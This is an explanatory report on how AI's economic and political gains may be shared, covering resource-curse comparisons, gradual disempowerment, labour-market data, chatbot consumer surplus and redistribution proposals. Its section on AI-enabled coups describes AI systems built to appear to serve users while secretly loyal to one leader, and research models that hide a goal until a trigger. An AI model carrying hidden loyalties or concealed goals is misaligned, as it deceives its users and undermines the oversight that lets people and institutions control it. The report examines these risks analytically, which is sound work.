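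Drago and Laine argue that citizens could lose their leverage as customers, because companies could instead serve states and wealthy owners, whose wants range from military power to colonies on Mars. They also expect competition between countries to discourage sharing, since a state that taxes its AI companies to pay a basic income might fall behind one that lets them invest the money.

They expect this curse to be stronger than the resource curse. Oil runs out, which gives oil states a reason to develop other industries, and those states still need human soldiers and officials. AI keeps improving and could do those jobs too.

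Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, company taxes provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. By this measure the curse has barely begun, because personal income taxes and social security contributions still provide about half of the average OECD government's revenue. A high share from companies would not prove that a government was neglecting its people, since Norway gets much of its revenue from oil and still looks after its citizens.

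### What oil has done to governments

The evidence on oil and democracy is not fully settled. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013) reviews the research and finds robust evidence that petroleum helps authoritarian governments stay in power, increases some kinds of corruption, and, under certain conditions, is associated with the outbreak of violent conflict in poor and middle-income countries. The finding about authoritarian governments does not imply that oil destroys democracies. If AI has a similar effect, it may do more to keep existing dictatorships in power than to create new ones.

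Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, dispute even the link between oil and dictatorship. Comparing Saudi Arabia with Denmark reveals little about the effect of oil, because the two also differ in history, religion and neighbours. Haber and Menaldo instead followed each country over time and found no pattern of countries becoming less democratic as they came to depend more on oil or minerals. In the version published in 2011, they argued that earlier studies covered too few years and did not properly account for lasting differences between countries.

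Cause and effect may also run the other way. NYU DRI's *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010) describes work by Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte, who found that countries with abundant resources tend to have better institutions and faster growth. They argue that war and bad government make countries depend on resources. This could happen if other industries fail in such places while oil production continues.

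Andersen and Ross replied to Haber and Menaldo in *The Big Oil Change* (2014). Using the same data, which cover 1800 to 2006, they argued that oil became an obstacle to democracy only after the 1970s. An average over two centuries can hide an effect that began so late. Until the 1970s, foreign companies had kept much of the profit. Governments then nationalised their oil industries just as prices rose, which gave rulers far more money to spend.

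This reply is plausible. Oil may have freed rulers from depending on their citizens, but only once the revenue reached the treasury. Similarly, AI would make a government independent of its citizens only if the government collected much of the income from it. If private companies kept that income, the government would still need to raise money, and the companies would gain the leverage that citizens had lost.

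Oil states also differ widely in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine's best example is a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each then had a single autocrat for decades. Between 1995 and 2014, both received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources.

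| Child deaths per 1,000 births | 1971 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Oman | 159 | 9 |
| Equatorial Guinea | 263 | 109 |

Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the dangers rulers faced. Oman's sultan fought a communist-led rebellion until the mid-1970s, which gave him good reason to win people's loyalty with public services. When protests spread through the Arab world in 2011, he promised 50,000 new jobs. A ruler who doesn't need taxpayers can therefore still share generously, as long as he has reason to fear a revolt.

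Drago and Laine doubt that this would protect people from a government with advanced AI. The ruler would still have no economic reason to invest in them, and he could return to repression once the danger had passed. He could also use better surveillance to find opponents early and armed drones to defeat them. Oman is evidence for the optimists' view that such states can share, but also for the pessimists' view that governments share under pressure.

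### Why Norway escaped

Norway found large amounts of oil in 1969. It put much of the revenue into a public wealth fund that was worth more than $1.7 trillion when Drago and Laine wrote, or over $300,000 for each resident. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, whom they quote, attributes this success to the institutions Norway had before the oil. It had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials, working courts and an active press. A 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

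Botswana's history suggests that a country can do well out of its natural resources without starting rich or having a long democratic history. Van der Ploeg (2011), in *Natural Resources*, names it beside Norway as a country that has done so. Botswana found its first big diamond deposit in 1967, a year after independence, when it was among the poorest countries in the world. It has held regular elections ever since, and in 2024 voters removed the party that had governed for 58 years.

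These cases are encouraging for countries that are already democracies. But Norwegians kept their jobs after the oil arrived, and their work still provides most of the state's revenue. Norway shows that good institutions can control a great deal of unearned money while citizens still have leverage. Nobody knows whether the same institutions would work if citizens lost that leverage.

### Votes and property without leverage

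Optimists can argue that pensioners already live without economic leverage. Most don't work or serve in armies, yet pensions are among the largest items in rich countries' budgets. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and politicians are afraid to offend them. Perhaps a whole population could rely on its votes in the same way.

However, pensioners have allies among workers, who have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. A government that stopped paying pensions would anger people whose work it needs. If nobody's work were needed, voters would have no such allies. The reply also assumes that governments will keep obeying election results, but the pessimists' main claim is that disobeying them would become easier. Kulveit and colleagues think elections could continue but matter less, as politicians came to rely on AI systems for advice and for drafting and carrying out laws. 80,000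 Hours adds that AI could change the world so quickly that elections would come too rarely to have much influence.

Governments would not necessarily take advantage of this. Officials may believe in democracy, and 80,000 Hours expects voters, journalists and civic groups to fight hard to keep the power they have. Many democracies have survived leaders who wanted to stay in office. But some of those leaders failed because judges, election officials or generals refused to help them, and AI may one day do these people's work.

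The owners of AI also depend on courts and police, which gives the public some power over the owners as long as judges and police officers come from the public. If machines enforced the law, owners would need only the consent of whoever commanded the machines.

Owners might not feel safe under such a ruler. Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia when police arrested him in 2003, and he lost his oil company, Yukos, to the state. That risk gives rich people a selfish reason to defend independent courts and elections. Some may still prefer a private deal with the ruler, especially if voters want to tax them heavily.

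### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes how people could lose their influence over economies, cultures and states without anyone planning it. Kulveit and colleagues think these systems serve people fairly well at present for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting or boycotting a company. The systems also need people to function, so they tend to fail if they neglect human needs too badly. AI could weaken both kinds of influence, even if every AI system does exactly what its users ask.

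In the United States, household spending makes up about 70% of the economy and workers receive about 60% of national income, so the economy consists largely of people making things for one another. AI could change this through ordinary competition. A company that lets AI make its decisions may beat one that waits for a manager's approval. Employers also have a reason to replace workers with machines, because they must pay social contributions and follow safety rules only for people. If wages fall as a result, workers can buy less, and companies have less reason to make what workers want.

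Culture has also depended on people. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, but AI systems could keep producing and spreading one whatever happened to its human followers. In the paper's early and mostly harmless example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes produced an erratic, hostile character called Sydney in 2023. Users shared the conversations online, the conversations became training data for later models, and other companies' models could then easily imitate the character. Developers noticed and now usually adjust their products to prevent this, so the case also shows people correcting an unwanted change.

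A change in one area could make the others worse. A company that replaces its workers with AI has more money for lobbying and advertising, which the tobacco industry used for decades to protect itself. If this weakens regulation, the company can replace more people. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people depend on the government instead of an employer. The government, which until now has depended on their taxes, could then threaten to stop their payments.

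This is a serious problem for optimists who rely on redistribution, because a successful programme could share AI's benefits and still leave people comfortable but powerless, which would not be a democratic outcome. Kulveit and colleagues call this condition relative disempowerment.

They also describe a worse case, in which AI-run activity outbids people for land, energy and raw materials until many cannot afford necessities. That case requires more assumptions, because someone has to be the buyer and the owners of AI companies are currently people. If those owners remained in charge, the economy would serve them instead of everyone, which is close to what Drago and Laine predict. For the economy to stop serving any humans, the owners would have to lose control too, perhaps because AI systems in effect owned themselves.

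*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. People who see their influence shrinking might interrupt that progress, and American voters were already restricting data centres in 2026, despite the industry's spending. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that companies will have more money and better means of persuasion by the time people have lost much of their influence.

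AI could also help people defend themselves. It could read every contract a ministry signs, help a tenant take a landlord to court, or let a few volunteers run a campaign that once needed paid staff. 80,000 Hours suggests that it could make direct democracy easier by combining many people's preferences. People could use AI in these ways without a friendly government, but they would need AI they can afford and trust. An assistant might give advice that subtly favours the company that built it. Competing developers and open-weight models would reduce this danger, but people would lose much of that protection if a few companies kept the best systems to themselves.

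### AI-enabled coups

AI could also help someone take power deliberately. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them may refuse to cooperate. In Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a head of state, a senior officer or the leader of an AI company could use AI to get around this problem in several ways.

The most direct way to take away citizens' leverage is to replace people with AI systems that obey one leader instead of the law. Such systems would not refuse an unlawful order, and they could keep the country running during a general strike. Militaries will probably be careful about this, but they could hurry if they fear a rival country.

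Someone who controlled an AI company might also secretly build systems that appeared to serve users but were loyal to him. If those systems helped design later ones, the hidden loyalty could spread to other institutions. Researchers have built experimental models that conceal a goal until a particular condition occurs. This shows that concealment is possible, but not that it would survive an army's tests.

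Finally, a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves. They would then have better strategic advice and weapons research than the legislators, judges and rival companies who might try to stop them.

80,000 Hours notes that coups almost never happen in mature democracies. It also thinks AI may discourage them, because a leader who isn't sure the machines will obey him takes a great risk by relying on them. Most powerful people would lose from someone else's coup, so they have a strong reason to prevent one. Exclusive access is possible only if one developer is far ahead of its rivals, which depends largely on how much AI speeds up AI research.

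Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, want to strengthen such rivalry with checks and balances among people, states, companies and AI systems. They acknowledge that their proposals presuppose a liberal democracy with a market economy. The proposals might therefore help a democracy protect itself, but they offer little to people whose democracy has already failed.

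Rivalry among the powerful doesn't guarantee everyone else a share either. For about 500 years, hundreds of noble families in Venice kept one another from becoming king, while most residents had no vote. Competing politicians or companies have a reason to court the public only as long as the public has something to offer them.

A regime that took power with AI could last longer than earlier dictatorships. 80,000 Hours points out that AI systems could keep pursuing a ruler's aims indefinitely, even after the ruler dies. Davidson and his co-authors think safeguards could greatly reduce the risk of a coup, but only if governments and companies adopt them before AI can meaningfully assist one.

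### Would a share secured now last?

People have the most leverage while employers, treasuries and armies still need them, but they may not feel any need to use it then. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can rise for some time before they fall, so people might be doing well until shortly before they lose their bargaining power.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. At that speed, a government's four-year term would contain at least 40 years of change at the usual pace. The paper also argues that agreements to share power will be feasible only if people work on them beforehand. An early agreement may also be easier to reach. Forethought argues that leaders who don't yet know who will come out ahead have reason to accept limits on everyone, and the eventual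 winner would have less reason to do so.

But an agreement also has to survive after one side loses its leverage. India's princes made this kind of agreement. More than 500 of them ruled their own states when British rule ended in 1947. They gave up their territories to join the new country, and in return the constitution guaranteed many of them yearly payments. In 1970 the government tried to stop the payments by presidential order, but the Supreme Court overruled it. The next year, after the governing party won a large majority, parliament amended the constitution to abolish the payments, ending the guarantee after about 20 years.

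The princes were a small, rich minority, and most Indians had no reason to defend the princes' income. If every citizen received a share of AI's profits, far more people would object to losing it. The form it takes may also matter. A government can end a yearly payment by leaving it out of the budget. If citizens owned shares in AI companies under the same law as other investors, confiscating those shares would also alarm the other investors. This protection works only while those investors depend on the law too.

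Drago and Laine doubt that institutions alone can keep such promises. They want developers to focus on AI that makes people more productive, so that governments and companies still need people. That would preserve citizens' leverage instead of trying to replace it, but it would work only while people add something that machines cannot provide more cheaply.

The American South shows that a right can remain in the constitution but go largely unenforced once the power behind it is gone. The Fifteenth Amendment gave Black men the vote in 1870, and federal troops helped to protect it until 1877. Southern states later introduced literacy tests, poll taxes and other barriers. In Louisiana, the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904. The amendment still had some value, because it gave Congress a legal basis for the Voting Rights Act of 1965. But Black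 Americans won that law by using the leverage they still had, through marches, boycotts and the votes of those who had moved north.

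## Who has gained from AI so far?

By late 2026, many people found AI useful, and a few had made enormous fortunes from it. Its effect on most people's jobs and pay was still small, although it seems to have hurt young workers in some occupations. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, and nearly all of it concerns AI that works alongside people.

### How much inventors usually keep

The history of innovation supports the optimistic view that AI's benefits will spread. The Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators after the Second World War kept only about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations, according to *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Nearly all the rest went to customers, mostly through lower prices.

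He estimates that innovators keep 7% of the value at first, and that their profits then shrink by about 20% a year as rivals copy them. If an invention is worth 100 a year to society, its maker earns 7 in the first year, 5.6 in the second and 4.5 in the third. At a discount rate of 9% a year, these profits total about 2.2% of the invention's value. If imitation were slower and profits shrank by only 5% a year, the maker's share would roughly double, to 4.5%.

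Nordhaus calculated an average for the whole economy, and some companies have kept far more than that. An AI developer might too, if rivals could not catch up. His figure also comes from a period when most customers earned wages they could spend on the cheaper goods.

### What chatbots are worth to their users

Consumer surplus is the difference between what a product is worth to a buyer and what the buyer pays. It hardly appears in official statistics when the product is free. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, estimated it by asking American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in return for a payment. They surveyed 1,491 people in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026. Each person saw one amount, chosen at random from seven between $1 and $500.

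In March 2026, the average user would have wanted $124.50 to give up generative AI for a month, up from $98 the year before. For 115 million users over 12 months, that comes to $172 billion. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* gives a later estimate of $183 billion a year for July 2026, 58% more than a year earlier. The number of users was still growing, but the average value per user had fallen slightly since March.

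The typical user gains much less than the average suggests. Half of users would have given up chatbots for about $11 a month. If every user valued them at that amount, the total would be $16 billion a year. About 12% refused even $500, and this group accounts for roughly half of the $172 billion estimate. Frequent use was the best predictor of a high value. Income made little difference, and a college degree made no detectable difference. So among chatbot users, the gains don't seem to go mainly to the rich.

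The survey could overstate or understate how much people value chatbots. People may answer differently when real money is at stake, and they usually ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it. The researchers also left out harms such as lost skills. However, they counted anyone who refused $500 as if $500 were enough, and losing chatbots for a year might hurt more than twelve times as much as losing them for a month.

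American consumers received about 93% of the total value from AI in 2024 and companies kept the rest, according to slides from a talk at Ivey Business School that compare a consumer surplus of $97 billion with company revenues of about $7 billion. Brynjolfsson, Collis and their co-authors likewise compare their $172 billion surplus with worldwide consumer spending of $14.2 billion, but the spending figure is a forecast from July 2025, and revenues have grown enormously since. By early December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had combined annualised revenue of about $130 billion. Much of that comes from businesses and other countries, so it isn't directly comparable with the American surplus, and revenue overstates what companies keep after costs. The 93% estimate still looks out of date, though consumers probably still get most of the value from their own use of chatbots.

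### How fast do prices fall?

Users also gain when an expensive ability becomes cheap. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the price per token of models that reached a given test score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test, with a median of 50. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at the research group MIT FutureTech, reports that the cost of reaching a given score fell much more slowly, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

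The estimates differ partly because Epoch AI measured the price per token, while Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of running the whole test. Newer models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. Suppose an older model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 500 tokens for an answer, so the answer costs half a cent. A newer model costs only $1 per million tokens but uses 20,000, so its answer costs 2 cents. The price per answer has quadrupled even though the price per token has fallen by 90%, but the new answer may be much better.

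The cost of a completed task matters more to a buyer, so the slower estimate is the better guide. Even at that rate, the cost falls by a factor of 5 a year, so a task that costs $25 today would cost $1 in two years. This is strong evidence for the optimists where older abilities are concerned, but the newest abilities can still be expensive. OpenAI introduced a $200-a-month subscription in December 2024, when its standard one cost $20.

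### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence for the pessimists comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks AI could take over or speed up. Software development and customer service are in the most exposed group, and home health care is among the least exposed occupations.

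They found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in their sample rose by 6% after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and by 4% even in the group most exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. That is a 19% fall relative to the less exposed groups, compared with 15% a year earlier. Older workers had no comparable gap.

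Employers mostly did this by hiring fewer young people, and base pay hardly changed. Employment fell where people use AI to do a task for them, but was flat or rising where they use it as a helper. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the same research, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) suggest that young workers were affected more because AI is good at knowledge that people have written down. Young workers bring mostly that kind of knowledge from college, while older ones have also learned from experience.

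The researchers don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, some of the differences began before ChatGPT, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates the figures monthly, reported in October 2026 that the decline in exposed occupations had deepened, but that the losses before 2024 probably had causes other than AI. The yearly rate of decline for young workers in exposed jobs eased from 4.3% in June (ADP Research) to 3% in July (Richardson, *Canaries Dashboard*), though one month is too little to call a recovery.

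### Is remote work to blame?

Remote work may help explain the weak junior hiring that has been linked to AI. Many jobs that AI can help with can also be done from home, and *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that beginners are harder to train when they are not in the office and that remote work spread shortly before chatbots did. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, summarise the research on this explanation. Lambert and Schindler found that the link between AI and weak junior hiring weakens once they account for remote work. In Germany, Arntz and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of AI on young workers after accounting for remote work and the recession. Ando and colleagues studied 110 economies and found that advertised vacancies had fallen in exposed occupations, but not significantly more for junior posts than for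 senior ones. The Stanford researchers, however, say the gap they found remains when they control for remote work.

Graduate unemployment figures give another reason for doubt. In June 2026, unemployment was 5.7% among recent American graduates and 4.1% among all workers, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). But Fairlie and Wu, whom Rost and Stephany also cite, found no significant rise in graduates' unemployment relative to other people's. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI.

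These findings can be compatible with the 19% gap. A graduate who wanted to write software and now serves coffee doesn't count as unemployed, but she is missing from the figures for software developers. In the second quarter of 2026, 42% of recent graduates were in jobs that don't usually require a degree, according to New York Fed data in *The Capability Transfer* (2026). That share was also high before ChatGPT, so on its own it is weak evidence of AI's effect.

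Rost and Stephany then asked 1,435 managers of German firms, in mid-2026, to imagine needing extra capacity for a long time. They told some managers, chosen at random, that the work was standardised, and the others that it required judgement. Managers were less willing to use AI instead of hiring a beginner when the work required judgement, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. Before the experiment, the managers had also said they expected AI to reduce their hiring of both experienced workers and beginners over the next two years, especially of beginners. Managers don't always do what they expect, and the sample has too many large firms to represent Germany. Still, these answers make it harder to attribute the whole gap to remote work.

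Even if AI did cause the losses, new jobs may take longer to appear. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) examines automation in 84 American industries between 1978 and 1998, and separates employment in existing businesses from employment in new ones. Automation can remove jobs from existing businesses straight away, but new businesses take years to grow. The main ADP sample contains only firms with several years of records, so it misses jobs at start-ups. The researchers using this sample say the gap remains when they include firms that enter or leave the data, though ADP's customers may not be typical of new businesses.

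### Does AI help weaker workers catch up?

Within a job, AI often helps the least skilled most. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) describes two studies of this effect. In an experiment with 453 professionals, those with access to ChatGPT finished writing tasks in 40% less time and produced work that graders rated 18% better, and those who started out weakest improved most. Among 5,172 customer-support agents at one company, an AI assistant increased problems solved per hour by 15%. Beginners gained most, while the best agents became slightly faster but the quality of their work sometimes fell a little.

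An experiment in Kenya had a different result. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave an AI adviser to some of 640 small-business owners. Owners whose businesses had been doing well improved their results by about 15%, but struggling owners did about 8% worse, perhaps because they asked for help with harder problems or couldn't tell good advice from bad. AI may narrow gaps when a company has already defined the task but widen them when people must decide for themselves what to do.

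Greater productivity doesn't guarantee higher pay either. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records of their pay and hours. They found that chatbots had no measurable effect on either, and could rule out average effects of more than 2%. Their data end in 2024, before AI agents were in wide use. Freelancers, who have no employer to protect them from a fall in demand, have done worse. Marciniak cites research by Hui, Reshef and Zhou, who found that freelance writers and illustrators lost work and income after ChatGPT and image generators appeared, and that a good record didn't protect them.

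So the optimists can claim that AI makes ordinary workers better at their jobs. They cannot yet show that workers are paid for it.

### Revenue without much profit

Most companies that buy AI report little gain from it so far. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of companies reported that AI had some effect on their operating earnings, roughly the same share as the year before. These are managers' own estimates, and a company that uses its savings from AI to cut prices may report no effect even though its customers gain. Research by Babina and colleagues, which Marciniak cites, found that American firms that invested more in AI grew faster, but that larger firms got most of this growth.

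The companies that sell AI have done far better, at least in revenue. Anthropic recently reported annualised revenue of $81 billion, according to Adevărul's *Lovitură pentru giganții AI*, a Romanian newspaper article based on American reports. Annualised revenue is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. OpenAI's was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its target, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in NDTV Profit's *Is AI Boom Hitting A Wall?*. In September, Axios had reported almost $70 billion, citing unnamed sources. The two OpenAI figures can't both be right unless they measure different things, and neither comes from published accounts.

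Even so, share prices have fallen sharply. Stanciuc's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026) reports that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost 4.4% after the November elections. A chart in Bomey's *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (2026) shows that Nvidia lost 47.5% of its value and the technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost 17.9% between 6 October and 20 November. The seven largest technology companies together lost more than $4 trillion in about six weeks, according to The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026). Investors worried about debt and whether the spending would pay off, but part of Nvidia's fall came from a scandal over its leadership. Nvidia fell another 8% on the morning of 4 December, after the news about OpenAI's revenue.

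People who bought Nvidia shares early were still much richer. At $139 that morning, a share cost about eight times as much as when ChatGPT appeared, adjusted for a share split. People who bought in October 2026 had lost about half their money.

A fall in share prices reduces the wealth of owners, but nobody else receives what they lose. It means that investors now expect lower profits, which would be good for customers if the reason is competition and bad for everyone if AI turns out to be less useful than investors hoped. A calculation by Nordhaus fits the first possibility. He found that the rise in internet companies' shares between 1995 and 2000 would have made sense if those companies could have kept about 90% of the value they created, but innovators had normally kept about 2%. By October 2002, the Nasdaq had lost more than three-quarters of its value.

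The internet kept spreading after that crash. American telephone and network companies had raised their yearly investment from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, but by 2002 it had fallen to $49 billion. Several went bankrupt, but people used their cables for years. AI chips become obsolete much faster than cables, as Marciniak notes, so an AI crash would leave less behind for the public to use.

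### The labour share

If AI were already moving income from workers to owners, the labour share should fall, and it has. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that workers received 53.8% of the output of American non-farm businesses in the third quarter of 2025, then the lowest share since its records began in 1947.

The figure fits the pessimists' case but is weak evidence for it. The share was above 60% around 2000, so most of the decline came before ChatGPT, and economists also blame trade, weaker unions and the growth of very profitable companies. The share also fluctuates from quarter to quarter, and the bureau often revises it. An effect of AI on one age group in some occupations would be too small to see in the figure.

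### Rich and poor countries, large and small firms

AI has spread quickly among people and more slowly among businesses. The share of American adults who use generative AI rose from 45% in August 2024 to 56% in November 2025, according to surveys in *What is Generative AI Worth?* The Census Bureau found that the share of American businesses using AI rose from about 18% to 22% in the eight months after it widened its question to include all business functions. The bureau counts a corner shop and a supermarket chain as one business each, so the share of workers whose employer uses AI is probably higher.

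The differences between countries are larger. Microsoft's AI diffusion report estimated that 24.7% of working-age people in richer countries used AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1% in poorer ones. Both shares had grown by about 8% from six months earlier, when they were 22.9% and 13.1%, so the gap widened from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points. Anthropic's Economic Index, which tracks the use of Claude, found in September 2025 that a country with 1% more income per person had about 0.7% more use per person. At that rate, a country ten times as rich as another would use Claude about five times as much per person. Claude's users are often programmers in rich countries, so this may exaggerate the gap for AI in general.

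Free Chinese models reach some people whom American companies don't. Microsoft estimated that people in Africa use DeepSeek two to four times as much as people elsewhere. Its chatbot is free and doesn't require a bank card, which many Africans lack. This supports the optimists' view that competition spreads AI's benefits without any government arranging it. But people who use a chatbot on DeepSeek's computers depend on DeepSeek, just as ChatGPT users depend on OpenAI. They can avoid this only by downloading a model and running it themselves, which requires suitable computers and reliable electricity.

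### How wide use and concentrated ownership go together

Suppose a billion people each gain $100 a year from a chatbot, after paying for it, and the company makes $2 a year in profit per user. The company keeps only about 2% of the total value, as Nordhaus would expect. But if 1,000 people own the company in equal shares, each receives $2 million a year, or 20,000 times as much as a user gains. Optimists can therefore be right that nearly all the benefit goes to the public even if pessimists are also right that AI is making a few people vastly richer than everyone else.

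The gains also differ in kind. The owner's $2 million is money that can be invested or donated to politicians, but a user's $100 is the value of saved time and better answers, which she can't use that way. AI could therefore make nearly everyone's life easier while political influence becomes more unequal.

We can't infer much about full automation from any of this. Today's users mostly have wages or other income, and a free chatbot adds to that income. The typical American user values chatbots at about $11 a month, while a typical full-time worker earns about $5,000 a month. If AI took away that worker's wage, even a chatbot many times as useful would not make up for the loss.

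Early effects on jobs could be a poor guide to later ones. They may look worse because jobs are lost before new ones appear, or better because wages can rise until machines can do most tasks, as in Korinek and Suh's model. The figures below come from a period when employers still need most people's work.

| Group | Measure | Latest value | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| American users | Value of chatbots beyond what users pay | $183 billion a year, July 2026 | Up 58% in a year |
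| Users everywhere | Cost of reaching a fixed test score | Falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, 2025 estimate | Down |
| American workers of all ages | Employment in the ADP sample since November 2022 | +6%, June 2026 | Up, but less in exposed jobs |
| American workers aged 22 to 25 | Employment in exposed jobs compared with other jobs | 19% lower, June 2026 | Gap widening |
| Recent American graduates | Unemployment | 5.7%, June 2026 | Up over three years |
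| American workers as a whole | Share of business output | 53.8%, third quarter of 2025 | Down since about 2000 |
| Companies surveyed by McKinsey | Share reporting any effect of AI on earnings | 37%, 2026 | Roughly flat |
| AI developers | Annualised revenue | Anthropic $81 billion, OpenAI $50 billion, late 2026 | Anthropic up, OpenAI flat for two months |
| Nvidia's shareholders | Share price | $139, 4 December 2026 | Down by about half since early October, but about eight times the 2022 price |
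| People in poorer countries | Share of working-age people using AI | 14.1%, second half of 2025 (richer countries 24.7%) | Up, but further behind |

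## How could a society share the gains, and what would each method pay?

A government can tax the owners of AI and distribute the money, give everyone a share of the ownership, or provide computing power or AI services instead of money. Workers can also own the companies that employ them. Some of these methods could in principle pay people enough to live on, but the plans that politicians and AI companies discussed in 2026 would pay far less.

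### Cash for everyone

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular payment to every member of a society, whether or not they work. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) surveys ways to share the gains and reports that experiments with such payments have generally improved well-being and reduced work only slightly. In one of the largest American trials, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman helped to fund, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. They worked about 1.3 hours less a week than a comparison group. But the recipients knew the money would stop, and nobody had to pay higher taxes for it, so the trial is weak evidence of the effects of a permanent payment to everyone.

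According to the survey, no country has permanently adopted a UBI, though the Marshall Islands, a Pacific country of about 40,000 people, may now be an exception. In November 2025 it began paying resident citizens about $200 every three months from a US-financed trust fund.

A universal basic income of $16,000 a year, roughly the official poverty line for an American living alone, would cost $5.5 trillion for 342 million people. That is about 18% of the country's output and slightly more than the federal government now collects in all taxes. If AI doubled output, the same payment would cost 9% of it, provided the government could tax whoever received the new income.

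As wages shrank, most of the money would have to come from owners of capital, who can avoid tax by moving their capital abroad. Land can't be moved, but income from land and other natural resources is too small to cover the cost. A tax on consumption doesn't discourage saving as long as the rate stays the same. Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, whose work the survey covers, think it could be the main tax while wages are still declining. It takes a larger share of income from poor people, because they save less, but an equal payment to everyone can more than compensate them.

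Another proposal in the survey would require companies to buy a government permit before building AI chips or robots, and would distribute the proceeds to citizens. This resembles a tax on capital but is harder to evade, because companies must pay before they build.

### Shares, computing power and services

Under universal basic capital, people receive shares instead of cash. Growiec and colleagues describe one plan in which large companies give part of their value to a public fund, which then issues equal "supershares" to everyone. According to the survey, people must not be able to sell or accumulate these shares. Russia's voucher program shows why. In 1992, the government gave each citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and a small group of buyers gained control of much of the country's industry.

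Altman suggested in 2024 that everyone might instead receive a slice of a future model's computing power, to use, sell or donate. If the world had 20 million advanced AI chips and each rented for $2 an hour, a year's use of all of them would be worth $350 billion, or about $43 for each person on Earth. People with skills, data or customers could earn more than that by using their slice. Most others would probably sell theirs, and companies would end up with the computing power anyway.

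Governments can also provide AI services directly. Swiss public universities released a free open-weight model, Apertus, in 2025, and Estonia began giving secondary-school pupils AI accounts the same year. These services are cheap to provide and could be very valuable where doctors and teachers are scarce, but they don't provide people with an income.

Worker ownership would change who benefits when a company automates. In the insurance office described earlier, the staff earned 60 and the owners 40 until the office rented an AI system for 10 that did half the work. If the staff had owned the office, they would have shared 90 instead of 100, but done only half as much work. This protects people who work at a worker-owned company when it automates, but not pensioners, children or the unemployed. It also ties workers' savings to the company that pays their wages, so they can lose both at once.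 The leading AI developers employ too few people for their employees' shares to make much difference to the rest of society.

### What still works when machines do every task

Growiec and colleagues compare these policies in a model where output needs both physical capital, including chips and robots, and thinking, which people or AI software can supply. In this model, if AI remains a tool, inequality rises at first and then falls back, because human thinking is still scarce. If AI fully automates some tasks, output rises more and the extra inequality may last longer, but the remaining human tasks eventually limit output and pay well. If AI can do every task, human work becomes unnecessary and the owners of physical capital receive almost all income.

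The long-run results for policy are the same in the first two situations.

| Policy | While some tasks still need people | Once AI can do every task |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares in capital | Ownership and incomes become more equal | Same effect, and only the ownership of capital now determines incomes |
| Tax on capital, chips or robots, paid out equally | Incomes become more equal, ownership does not | Same effect |
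| Permits to build chips and robots, paid out equally | Same as the tax on capital | Same effect |
| Tax on land or energy, paid out equally | Weaker effect | Weaker effect |
| Tax on consumption, paid out equally | Weaker effect | Weaker effect, and it may fail if AI systems use much of the output themselves |
| Tax on AI use, paid out equally | Helps at first, then fades | No lasting effect |

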